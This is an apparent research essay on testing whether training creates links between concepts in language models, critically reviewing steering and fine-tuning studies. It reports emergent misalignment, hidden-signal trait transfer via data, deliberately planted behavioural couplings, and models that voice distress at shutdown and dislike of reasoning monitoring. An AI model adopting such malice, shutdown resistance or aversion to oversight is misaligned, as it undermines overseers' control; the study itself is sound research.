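Differences in means carry less of this risk, because nobody optimises them to produce a behaviour, but adding a large multiple of one can still push activations out of their usual range. A researcher can measure how far activations on ordinary texts extend along v_A and keep the steered activations within that range. If cheerfulness rises only when the activations extend further along v_A than they do for any real wedding story, the experiment has found a side effect of steering rather than a link that the model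 uses.

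## How can one show that training created the link?

Suppose steering an instruction-tuned model towards weddings makes its text more cheerful. The model may have learned the link in pretraining, because most of what people write about weddings is happy. The researcher may have produced it by building the wedding direction from stories about happy weddings. Or instruction tuning may have created it, perhaps because the example answers included many wedding toasts. The finished model would behave the same way in each case, so finding the cause requires comparing it with other models.

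Rebuilding the wedding direction from balanced texts, as in the previous section, can rule out the researcher's texts as the cause. Using the same unbalanced texts in the base and tuned models is not enough, because a wedding direction that contains some cheerfulness steers both models towards cheerfulness but has more effect in whichever responds to it more strongly. If that is the tuned model, tuning will seem to have strengthened the link.

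### The same test on the base model

Suppose we steer a base model and its tuned version towards weddings, at strengths that make both write about weddings equally often. If cheerfulness rises by 0.3 points in the base model and 0.8 points in the tuned one, then 0.3 points of the link existed before tuning and the other 0.5 appeared during tuning.

Base models are hard to test because they often don't follow instructions. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour in checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-3-7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. For evil, they described an evil character called Alex rather than telling the model to be evil, and turned each question into a situation that Alex faced. Changing the format like this can itself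 change a direction or an effect, so it is worth testing the tuned model in the base model's format as well.

The size of a steering effect depends both on the direction and on how the model responds to it. To separate the two, one can steer each model with its own direction and with the other model's. The results might be:

| Steered with | Effect in base model | Effect in tuned model |
|---|---|---|
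| Base model's wedding direction | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Tuned model's wedding direction | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Switching models adds 0.4 points whichever direction we use, while switching directions adds only 0.1. So most of the change is in how the model responds to weddings, and the angle between the wedding and cheerfulness directions might not have changed.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried one of these swaps and found that directions from the pretraining checkpoints also steered the fully tuned model. This held even though the earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) with the direction at the end of pretraining. A trait's direction can therefore turn a long way during training and still produce that trait.

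### Subtracting what happened to other concepts

Instruction tuning tends to make a model friendlier in general. Steering towards any occasion might then produce more cheerful text in the tuned model than in the base model. To find out, we can repeat the test with control concepts such as chess, gardening and tax returns. Suppose their average effect on cheerfulness rises from 0.1 to 0.5 points. The extra increase for weddings is

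(0.8 − 0.3) − (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1

Economists call this a difference in differences. It assumes that weddings would have changed as much as the controls if tuning had not affected them specifically. Without the controls, the researcher would have overestimated the specific effect on weddings by a factor of five.

Whether 0.1 is a large difference depends on how much the controls vary. If their changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the change for weddings is only one standard deviation above average, which is unremarkable. With 19 controls, weddings would have the largest change of the 20 concepts one time in 20 even if nothing were special about weddings.

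The same subtraction works for cosines, once they are corrected for noise, but it can then show only that the geometry changed. It is especially important for cosines because concept directions tend to move together. In OLMo-3-7B, directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations, were computed as differences in means between harmful and harmless prompts. Their largest single rotation came between the base model and the first tuned version, and it was nearly the same for all seven. The average activations on harmful and harmless prompts also moved in step throughout training. Someone who tracked only violence might have attributed a much broader change to safety training.

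The result can also depend on the scale. If tuning doubled every steering effect, the effect for weddings would go from 0.3 to 0.6 and the effect for the controls from 0.1 to 0.2, giving a difference in differences of 0.2. On a logarithmic scale it would be zero, because both effects doubled. Differences in percentages can instead understate an effect near 100%, where there is little room to rise. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), therefore divides each increase by the room above the starting rate. An increase from 20% to 60% and one from 80% to 90% both count as 0.5.

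Choosing controls that start at a similar level avoids much of this. It also helps because how much something changes during training can be related to its starting level. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data with no intended preference for any animal. The models' favourite animals still shifted, and how much an animal's probability varied was strongly related to its probability before training.

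### Following the link through training

A comparison between a base model and its tuned version covers several stages of training at once. After pretraining, OLMo-3-7B learned first to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally to produce answers that a program could check. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured the effect of steering after each of these three stages. The imitation stage weakened only steering towards impoliteness. Steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened mainly in the preference stage, so the preference data are the first place to look for a cause.

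They also found usable directions for some traits within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Tuning therefore didn't create these directions, although it could still have created links between them. The directions may have formed even earlier, since the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text.

Some of the pattern of cosines among the seven harm directions was already present in the randomly initialised network. The prompts must have produced it, through shared words and sentence forms and perhaps because the harmless prompts came from the same collection for every kind of harm. The random network's directions also separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but they did little better than chance when the harmless prompts had the same structure as the harmful ones. Training can't have caused any overlap that appears in a randomly initialised copy, so such a copy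 is a useful control that takes little compute.

The seven directions reorganised mostly early in pretraining, and their cosines with one another changed little after that. When tuning began, the directions for privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to a direction for harm in general. This could be a real effect of tuning, since the other directions moved less, but the general direction was built partly from prompts about privacy and hate speech, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

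The directions' effect on behaviour changed much more. In the tuned model, directions from late pretraining modestly affected how often the model refused requests, while directions from after tuning could raise refusals sharply even at low strength. A researcher who looked only at the angles among the seven directions would have missed most of this change.

Checkpoints can show when a link appeared, but not which data caused it, because each stage of training contains many kinds of data. If the link between weddings and cheerfulness appears while the model is learning from example answers, the cause could be the wedding toasts among those answers or the many friendly answers about other topics, such as cooking.

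### Training copies of the model on one concept

To test whether training on concept A changes concept B, one can train some identical copies of the model on A alone and others on matched neutral data, then measure B in all of them. If A is weddings and B is cheerfulness, some copies could learn from matter-of-fact answers about weddings and the rest from equally matter-of-fact answers about office meetings. If the wedding copies then write more cheerfully about other topics than the office-meeting copies do, training on weddings must have caused the difference.

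In the best-known experiment of this kind, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security holes, without comment or explanation (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The resulting model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazi ideology and said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to those questions. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

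In Betley and colleagues' controls, copies trained on secure code didn't become malicious in this way. Nor did copies trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The content of the code therefore can't explain the result on its own. They suggest that the result depends on the intent the answers seem to express.

Betley and colleagues trained several copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code and several control copies on secure code, and tested both groups every ten steps. The probabilities that the models gave to malicious answers changed quickly at first in both groups, which separated only after about 40 steps. Without the controls, the early change would have looked like an effect of insecure code.

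These results show that training on insecure code brought out malice, but not that it created the link between the two. The model may already have associated sneaking security holes into someone's code with being malicious, in which case fine-tuning only used that association.

To test whether an earlier stage created the link, one has to run the experiment on models from before and after that stage. Betley and colleagues did this for post-training by also fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The fine-tuned base model answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web application for it to complete. It also became malicious, and at a higher rate than the instruction-tuned model in the same setting. The exact rates are uncertain, because an answer written as harmful code can count both as insecure code and as malice. Still, if the link already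 exists in the base model, post-training can't be necessary for it.

Training models to claim consciousness can similarly change the preferences they express. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to claim that they were conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) reports that the models then expressed sadness about being shut down and a dislike of having their reasoning monitored. They also wanted lasting memory and autonomy, and claimed to deserve moral consideration. None of these preferences appeared explicitly in the training text, and the models remained cooperative on practical tasks.

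This is direct evidence that training one trait can change others, and it doesn't rely on the angle between concept directions. The link probably comes from pretraining, because conscious characters in human writing usually also fear death and want freedom. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, so it depends on the starting model. Repeating the fine-tuning on base models would show whether post-training strengthened or weakened the link.

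### What the control copies need to match

The trained copies should be compared with copies fine-tuned on neutral data, as well as with the original model, because any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism shifted every measure of personality, empathy and moral judgement, compared with models that weren't fine-tuned. Shifts that large probably reflect the traits, but this comparison can't separate them from the effects of fine-tuning in general. The neutral data should match the data on A in format, length and style. If A is claims of consciousness, the neutral data should have the model talk about itself just as often without claiming to be conscious.

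As a different kind of control, Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded five small models for expressing feelings and a sense of self, and trained matching copies with the reward reversed, using five random seeds for each. The models trained to express feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on a test of truthfulness than the reversed ones, with little variation between seeds. This comparison cancels out damage that both kinds of training cause equally. But a 1-point gap could arise because expressing feelings lowered truthfulness, because denying them raised it, or both, so a neutral copy would still be useful.

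The data on A may also contain B in a form that no reader would notice. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a malicious model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence with an ominous number such as 666, and a model trained on the rest still became misaligned.

Yanagisawa and colleagues found the same effect with solutions to maths problems. A copy of Gemma-3-4B wrote the solutions after being told to love a particular animal, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the animal. Training another copy on the rest made it 13 percentage points more likely, on average, to name that animal as its favourite. Solutions from a copy with no such instruction had almost no effect. If a cheerful model writes the matter-of-fact answers about weddings, its cheerfulness may transfer to the model trained on them in the same way.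 Having an unrelated model write the answers should reduce this risk, since Yanagisawa and colleagues note that the transfer has been reliable only between models with the same starting weights.

Each kind of data needs several training runs, because two copies of a model trained on the same data might turn out differently. Asking one copy another thousand questions doesn't measure that variation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used a single seed for each configuration and notes that its error bars therefore leave out variation between runs.

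Finally, the copies should have learned A equally well. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows why. They trained five models to give unsafe answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers in others, such as home repairs. If p_A is the rate in the training domain and p_B the rate in another, the results fell close to a line

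Φ⁻¹(p_B) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of domains, models from different families, trained with different settings, fell on roughly the same line.

If the line has α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time should give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the repair rate should rise to 54%. The repair rate has then risen by 23 points, but the relation between the two domains is the same. A stronger link would put the model above the line.

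When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers instead of the first three, the line was less steep for all ten pairs of domains involving unsafe advice, so less of the behaviour spread once the models had learned it well. Steering at different depths in one of the models didn't show this pattern. How far a trait spreads in training and how steering towards it affects other behaviours therefore have to be measured separately.

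### Movement along a direction

Emergent misalignment also provides the best evidence that geometry can track how training changes behaviour. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues built directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. They prompted a model to show or suppress a trait, had another model discard answers that didn't comply, and computed the difference in mean activations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these directions predicted and controlled the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced.

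Let Δ be the change in a model's average activation on a fixed set of prompts between the start and end of fine-tuning. If v is the direction for a trait such as evil, rescaled to length 1, then v · Δ is how far the model moved along it. A model that moves further along the evil direction should also behave more maliciously. Interventions support this reading. According to Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting such vectors changes how misaligned a model is, and doing so during fine-tuning can substantially reduce the resulting misalignment.

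This relation is between a trait's direction and that same trait's behaviour, and it doesn't depend on the angle between two traits' directions. Suppose the directions for evil and sycophancy are perpendicular, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning moves the average activation by (3, 2). The activation moves 3 units towards evil and 2 towards sycophancy, so both traits increase. Now suppose the sycophancy direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.6 with evil, and fine-tuning moves the average activation by (4, −3). The activation moves 4 units towards evil but 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 towards sycophancy.

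If fine-tuning moved the model exactly along the first trait's direction, the cosine between the two directions would predict how far the model moved along the second. But fine-tuning also trains the model on the data's format, topic and style, which can push activations in other directions.

A better method is to measure movement along B's own direction, v_B, in the copies trained on A and subtract the movement in the neutral copies. A researcher can then retrain the copies on A while preventing movement along v_B. If they still learn A but B no longer increases, the spread from A to B probably depended on that direction.

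### Creating a link on purpose

*Behavioral Couplings* goes further than research on emergent misalignment because it creates the links deliberately. It invents three characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is fascinated by quantum physics and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the voice of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

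For each character, the researchers generated 1,000 documents that described both behaviours, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B to predict the mixture. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal. They trained other copies on only the documents or only the questions and answers.

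The second behaviour never appeared in the original models, after the documents alone or after the questions and answers alone. When models had both kinds of training, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. A model that had learned from the questions and answers to be interested in quantum physics now also wanted to subjugate humanity. In Qwen3.5-9B, the lowest rate was 49%, so the difference in differences was at least

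(49 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 49 percentage points

The first bracket is the effect of the questions and answers on a model trained on the documents, and the second is their effect on a model that was not. The questions and answers were the same in both cases, so hidden signals in them can't explain the result. The documents created the link, even though they had no visible effect on either behaviour by themselves. Comparing the models' ordinary answers before and after training on the documents would not have revealed the link.

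The link was also fairly specific. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on a different behaviour of the same type, such as loving eagles or being interested in chemistry, brought out the second behaviour in at most 10% of answers. For Acaciawl, the documents may have taught this directly, because their instructions included a rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The pattern was the same for the other two characters, although the instructions for their documents contained no such rule.

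The researchers then tested the link in Qwen3.5-9B in several other ways:

| Test | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the first behaviour, measure the second | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Steer towards the first, measure the second | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| The same after removing the overlap between directions | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Fine-tune on the second, measure the first | 100% | 97% | 0% |

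Neither prompting nor steering brought out the second behaviour in models that had not been trained on the documents. The link is training-induced entanglement because it appears only after a particular stage of training.

The researchers projected the second behaviour's direction out of the first behaviour's vector, which made the cosine between them exactly 0. Steering with the modified vector still produced the first behaviour in every answer, and the second remained about as common as before. The steering figures are the best results over all 32 layers and several strengths, with only ten answers for each setting, so they overstate the typical effect. Removing the overlap changed the count by one answer in ten for each character. But the models that had not read the documents gave no such answers at any tested setting, so picking the best setting can't explain the link.

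The procedure removed only one estimated direction at one layer, so the model might also represent the second behaviour along other directions. Still, this is another link that the angle between the two vectors would not have shown.

Ducky's link ran only one way. Training the model to discourage friendships didn't make it talk like a rubber duck, possibly because the training answers were in an ordinary voice and so taught it not to. The researchers could also block the link by first training the model to unlearn discouraging friendships. Fine-tuning it to talk like a rubber duck then no longer brought that behaviour out.

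The documents were synthetic and repeatedly stated the connection between the behaviours, so it is unclear how often ordinary training data create links this strong. The error bars also cover only variation between sampled answers, not between training runs. But the experiment shows that a developer can't rule out training as the cause just because no document mentions both behaviours. In a further test, one set of documents linked owls to acacia trees and another linked acacia trees to the South Korean city of Gumi. After fine-tuning on owls alone, the model named Gumi as its favourite city in every answer, although no document described a love of both owls and Gumi.

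## Did safety training tie the attribution of minds to harm?

The published evidence doesn't show that safety training tied the attribution of minds to harm. Kim and colleagues found that instruction tuning turned a direction for mind attribution away from a direction for refusing, and that removing a refusal direction made tuned models attribute more mind to machines, animals and themselves. The second result is reasonable evidence of a functional link between refusal and mind attribution, although the size of the effect varies greatly between models. But neither result isolates the effect of safety training, and the angle could have changed for reasons unrelated to harm.

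The claim appears in two papers. In March 2026, Kim and colleagues argued that safety training suppresses mind attribution but spares theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. In July, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) added a direction for the model's claims that it is conscious.

### Four directions from scripted answers

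Each direction is a difference in means between two sets of texts:

| Direction | Texts added | Texts subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusals: "I can't help with that request" | Compliance: "Sure, I can help with that" |
| Mind attribution | "I believe" that the average robot has consciousness | "I don't think" that it does |
| Consciousness | The model says it has experiences | The model says it isn't sentient |
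| Theory of mind | Correct judgements about a character's thoughts | Incorrect judgements |

The safety direction uses 260 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a compliant answer. The mind-attribution direction uses a psychological questionnaire about technology, animals and nature, including a question on the extent to which the ocean has consciousness, with added questions about chatbots. The consciousness direction uses 2,472 examples from the data behind *The Consciousness Cluster*. The theory-of-mind direction uses short stories about social situations.

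In the examples that Kim and colleagues give for safety, mind attribution and theory of mind, every answer ends with "It is because". The researchers take the activation at the last token, where the model is about to explain a refusal, a denial or a judgement.

### How far the directions moved

The angles of 97 and 122 degrees between safety and mind attribution come from the last of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. Averaged over all layers, the angle grew from 100 to 110 degrees. The table gives the average change in each direction's cosine with safety between the base model and the tuned one, along with two controls:

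| Compared with safety | Change in cosine |
|---|---|
| Mind attribution | −0.17 |
| Consciousness | −0.10 |
| Theory of mind | +0.001 |
| Control: same subjects, physical traits | +0.036 |
| Control: general topics | +0.117 |

The July paper's supplement gives −0.08 for consciousness instead of −0.10, a discrepancy too small to affect the argument.

The last layer is a poor choice for the main result. When Kim and colleagues chose which refusal direction to remove, they excluded the last fifth of the layers because directions near the output can be noisy. The angle between safety and theory of mind also changed at the last layer, from 85 to 77 degrees. This raised the cosine by 0.14, about a third the size of the change for mind attribution at that layer and in the opposite direction. At layer 14, where Kim and colleagues later added the consciousness vector to Llama, the angle between safety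 and consciousness grew only from 96 to 99 degrees.

Averaged over layers, the cosine between safety and mind attribution roughly doubled, from −0.17 to −0.34. Noise alone could produce this if the two directions had a reliability of about 0.5 or less in the base model.

### What the controls imply about zero

The first control keeps the subjects of the questionnaire but has questions about physical or functional traits, such as whether the average robot has durability. Its cosine with safety rose by 0.036, which was not significant (p = 0.228). The second control uses other subjects and non-mental traits, and its cosine rose significantly, by 0.117 (p = 0.007). The March paper reports both controls, and the July paper reports only the first.

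Kim and colleagues treat the second control as support for their claim, because its cosine with safety did not fall as mind attribution's did. But it also shows that an unrelated concept's cosine with safety can change during tuning, so zero is the wrong baseline. Relative to general topics, mind attribution's cosine with safety fell by 0.28 instead of 0.17. Theory of mind's fell by 0.12, so it no longer looks unaffected. Relative to the physical traits, the two falls are 0.20 and 0.04. The claim about mind attribution holds under either comparison, but the claim that tuning left theory of mind alone depends on which control is used.

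The significance tests treat the 32 layers as independent samples, but the layers aren't independent. For mind attribution, the tests give p < 0.001. Gangloff's results suggested that the layers of other models amount to about three independent stretches. If that is also true here, the same average and spread give p ≈ 0.16.

The same test also finds a highly significant difference between the two controls (t = −6.60), stronger than the difference between mind attribution and either control (t = −5.18 and −5.55). Because both controls are sets of neutral questions, the test can't show that mind attribution is special.

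A better test would treat concepts as the samples. Neither paper does this, but the published figures allow a rough version. The changes for theory of mind and the two controls have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Mind attribution lies 3.7 standard deviations below that mean. But with only three comparison concepts, the standard deviation is very uncertain, and allowing for this gives a p-value of about 0.09. The shift is suggestive, and the same gap measured against twenty control concepts would be convincing.

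### The safety direction leaves out harm

The safety direction is computed only from harmful requests, each paired once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer. Subtracting one set from the other cancels the harmfulness of the requests and leaves mainly the difference between refusing and complying. The angle between this direction and the mind-attribution direction therefore can't show that the model came to represent mind attribution as harmful.

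The distinction matters because models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that Kim and colleagues studied, *HARC* finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

Kim and colleagues used a different direction for their intervention. They recorded activations before the model answered, subtracted the mean for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones, and chose the version whose removal best stopped refusals. Both papers also call this a safety direction, but the reported angles do not involve the direction that was removed. Even a perfect measurement of the first direction would not show what removing the second one does. Reporting the cosine between the removed direction and mind attribution would be an easy improvement.

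### Refusing and denying both say no

A refusal begins with "I can't" and a denial with "I don't think". The safety direction adds the negative answers, while the mind-attribution direction subtracts them. Any component n that the negative answers share therefore pushes the cosine down, as it did when the tidy answer to every question was "no". If n is k times as long as the rest of each direction, and all these parts are perpendicular, the cosine is

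−k² / (1 + k²)

This is −0.17 when k is 0.46 and −0.34 when k is 0.72. So if tuning made the shared component 57% longer, that alone would produce the whole average shift, without changing how the model relates minds to safety. Such an increase is plausible because tuning teaches a model when to refuse, but neither paper measures it.

Wording could also explain why theory of mind's cosine with safety didn't change. The stories come from the test in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024). The test has equal numbers of true and false statements, so the correct answer is "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. If the scripted answers follow this pattern, n cancels and the cosine wouldn't change when n grows.

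The control with physical traits weakens this objection considerably. If Kim and colleagues worded the control's answers like the others, a denial that a robot is durable would contain the same n, and the control's cosine should have fallen too. It rose slightly, so negative wording can't be the whole explanation.

But the control also differs from the mind questions in the answer an ordinary assistant would give. The assistant would affirm the control traits, since robots are durable and cheetahs are fast, but it would usually deny that a television has emotions or that a mountain has free will. The control therefore subtracts an answer the assistant wouldn't give from one it would, while most of the mind-attribution pairs do the reverse. The safety direction is like the control in this respect, because a tuned assistant would refuse a harmful request.

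If tuning strengthens a general distinction between answers the model would give and answers it wouldn't, the cosines of mind attribution and consciousness with safety should fall and those of both controls should rise, as they did. For example, shared negative wording might lower the cosines of mind attribution and the physical-trait control by 0.07 each. If the stronger distinction then lowered the first by another 0.10 and raised the second by 0.10, the total shifts would be −0.17 and +0.03, close to the published values.

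This explanation is a conjecture that neither paper tests, and its two adjustable numbers can fit any two results. The theory-of-mind results count somewhat against it. If it were right, correct answers should also have moved towards safety, and they did so at the last layer but not on average. Still, the control doesn't rule out the explanation, because it changes both the kind of trait and the answer an assistant would normally give.

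### Removing the refusal direction

The interventions are better evidence than the angles because they measure changes in the models' answers. Kim and colleagues removed the refusal direction from three instruction-tuned models, and all three stopped refusing most harmful requests. Pooled across the three, the models' ratings of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 4.77 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ratings of animals' minds rose from 4.04 to 5.59. Their ratings of human minds rose from 7.00 to 7.57, which was not statistically significant.

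The pooled figures hide large differences. Each cell gives the average rating in the unmodified model, then after removal of the refusal direction, then after addition of the consciousness vector:

| Rating | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own consciousness | 5.34, 6.29, 7.61 | 1.88, 7.56, 7.28 | 0.00, 0.15, 5.98 |
| Animals | 6.23, 6.63, 7.35 | 3.02, 5.99, 8.04 | 2.92, 4.12, 7.21 |
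| Nature apart from animals | 5.73, 6.52, 7.32 | 0.76, 4.66, 7.36 | 0.41, 1.61, 6.33 |
| Technology | 4.84, 5.78, 7.14 | 0.82, 3.81, 7.14 | 0.01, 1.25, 6.02 |
| Humans | 6.91, 7.27, 7.58 | 6.64, 7.96, 6.79 | 7.72, 7.77, 6.84 |

Removal greatly changed Gemma-2-2B's rating of its own consciousness, moved Llama's by about a point and barely changed Gemma-2-9B's. Gemma-2-9B did stop refusing, so its weak result doesn't mean the removal failed. The model's rating of itself as an agent also rose, from 0.05 to 3.37.

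Kim and colleagues measured the angles only in Llama, where removal had its smallest effects on animals, nature and technology. The tuned Llama also doesn't attribute unusually little mind to any of the categories. In a survey of 500 US residents, the average ratings were 6.25 for animals, 2.57 for chatbots, 2.36 for the rest of nature and 1.86 for technology. Llama rated animals almost the same, at 6.23, and rated the other three categories far higher than people did. The pooled finding that safety-trained models underrate animal minds therefore comes from the two Gemma models, in which Kim and colleagues did not measure the angles.

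The size of the effect also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. In the March experiments, removal raised Gemma-2-9B's rating of its own consciousness by 1.97 points when it reasoned first, but by 0.22 when it answered directly. Gemma-2-2B's average answer to a single question about belief in God, converted to a 0-to-10 scale, rose by 6 points with reasoning and did not rise without it.

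Still, removing the direction raised nearly every mind rating in all three models, so something the direction affects also influences those ratings. This is a functional link from refusal to mind attribution, by the definition used for weddings and cheerfulness, and it is strong in one model and modest in the others.

### What the consciousness vector does

Kim and colleagues added the consciousness vector instead. The pooled effects were in the same direction as those of removal and about twice as large for most ratings. Ratings of the model's own mind rose to 7.04, and the average belief in 13 supernatural or disputed phenomena rose from 1.20 to 2.11 on a scale from 0 to 3.

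Self-ratings rose partly because of how Kim and colleagues chose the settings. They considered only settings that raised these ratings by 2 to 7 points, and favoured those with larger effects. The vector also changed answers about other things, which is more informative.

Those answers became much more uniform. After steering, the pooled ratings were 7.11 for humans, 7.54 for animals, 6.99 for the rest of nature, 6.95 for chatbots and 6.82 for technology. The models attributed nearly as much mind to a car or a television as to a person. Before steering, their ratings of chatbots, nature and technology were within 0.2 points of the averages from human respondents, but afterwards they were more than 4 points too high.

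The supernatural questions show the same pattern. Before steering, the averages ranged from 0.84 for vampires to 1.82 for hypnotism. With the published changes added, the averages for all 13 phenomena fall between 2.05 and 2.16, where 2 means "probably exists". A model that had gained more spiritual beliefs would presumably still find hypnotism more credible than vampires. The vector more likely makes the models give a similar, moderately high answer to almost any question of this kind.

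Steering also brought the models' answers to 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, closer to people's answers. Closeness was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model's distribution of answers matches the human one and which penalises overconfidence heavily. If 70% of people say yes to a question, a model that says yes 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.78, while a model that says yes half the time has a divergence of 0.08. Making a model less certain can therefore lower its divergence even if its opinions are no closer to people's. Steering lowered the divergence by 0.83 on average, but we can't tell from this measure alone how much of that reflects a change in opinions.

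Šekrst (2026) argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* that the vector encodes a disposition to give one kind of self-report, because it is derived by subtracting texts that deny consciousness from texts that affirm it. On this account, steering with the vector shows that the report depends on that disposition, not on any inner state that the report describes. This objection leaves open whether the disposition affects ratings of animals, but it is a good reason not to describe the experiment as restoring a sense of self. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) found that classifiers trained to detect models' underlying beliefs gave no clear evidence that the models' denials of sentience are untruthful.

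The geometry also doesn't explain why the two interventions have similar effects. At layer 14 of the tuned Llama, the consciousness vector and the safety direction have a cosine of −0.15, so projecting the safety direction out of the vector would leave about 99% of its length.

### Could the models simply be agreeing more?

A model that became more likely to agree, or to choose higher numbers, would rate animals, machines, ghosts and itself higher even if nothing in the model linked them to safety. But Kim and colleagues found that ratings of humans hardly rose and that scores on reasoning tests didn't change after removal, and both results seem to count against this explanation.

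However, ratings of humans had less room to rise. In Gemma-2-2B, removal raised them from 6.64 to 7.96, which is 39% of the distance to the top of the scale. Ratings of animals rose by 43% of their remaining distance. In Llama, the figures were 12% for humans and 11% for animals. They clearly differed only in Gemma-2-9B, at 2% for humans and 17% for animals. Neither paper reports these percentages, but they follow from the table of ratings. So in two of the three models, the flat ratings of humans aren't evidence against a general upward push.

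Unchanged reasoning scores are weak evidence too. On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, a model that says "true" more often can keep the same overall score, because it gains on the true statements and loses on the false ones. Street and colleagues found that LaMDA, an older Google model, answered "true" to every statement and still scored 50%. The other tests that Kim and colleagues used in July ask the model to choose a location or a lettered option, so a tendency to say yes would hardly affect the scores. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false statements would be more informative.

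Steering with the consciousness vector also lowered accuracy on HI-ToM, a test of what characters believe about one another's beliefs, by 6.8 points from 40.5% (p < 0.001). The July paper's summary says the shifts left theory of mind unimpaired, which is accurate for removal but not for steering.

Models of this kind often favour a particular answer. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun (2025) tested five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and a larger Gemma 2. When English questions with two options were reworded as yes-or-no questions, all five models chose the option that now meant "no" 31% to 203% more often. Four of the five leaned towards "no" even when it signalled agreement. Removing a refusal direction might weaken this bias, although Braun's tests used questions about legal texts, not ratings of minds.

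Other evidence suggests that removing refusal directions does more than make models say yes. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, it improved a model's detection of steering by 53% without meaningfully increasing false alarms. A model that just agreed more would have raised many false alarms. Removal also left the supernatural ratings in Kim and colleagues' study fairly spread out, from 1.35 for the Loch Ness monster to 2.00 for hypnotism. A general push toward agreement therefore explains the effects of the consciousness vector better than those of removal.

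Even a real change in ratings can be hard to interpret. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had eight models rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity, and compared the ratings with probes for the same four states. Steering along a probe usually moved the matching rating as expected. But a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of 32 cases, so a higher rating isn't enough to identify which state has changed. The cosine between two probes also explained only about 3% of the variation in how strongly one state's rating was associated with the other's probe.

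### Safety training is only part of instruction tuning

The base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B differ in everything that instruction tuning taught, including how to hold a conversation and how to talk about being an AI. Removing a refusal direction doesn't recreate a model that never had safety training, because the rest of the network has adapted to that training.

Kim and colleagues argue that training against malicious use unintentionally suppressed mind attribution. Their evidence is that the 260 harmful requests hardly mention minds. Another model scored each request for how much it attributed human qualities to the AI, and all but six received the lowest score. But the researchers selected these requests to build the direction. The requests are not Llama's training data, so they can't show what the training contained.

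Šekrst examined training data for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for its pretraining text, but about 2,660 times per billion in the example answers used for tuning. Tuning on these examples raised the share of the model's continuations that referred to itself as an AI from 1.8% to 31%. The next stage, which trained the model on preferred answers, reduced how often it claimed consciousness when asked directly, from 25% to 12%.

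So tuning directly taught OLMo 2 to deny being conscious. If Llama's tuning did the same, its self-denials may not be a side effect of learning to refuse harmful requests, and its answers about other minds could have changed because the denials generalized to similar questions. Training would still have entangled two concepts, but they would be attributing a mind to itself and attributing minds to others, rather than minds and harm.

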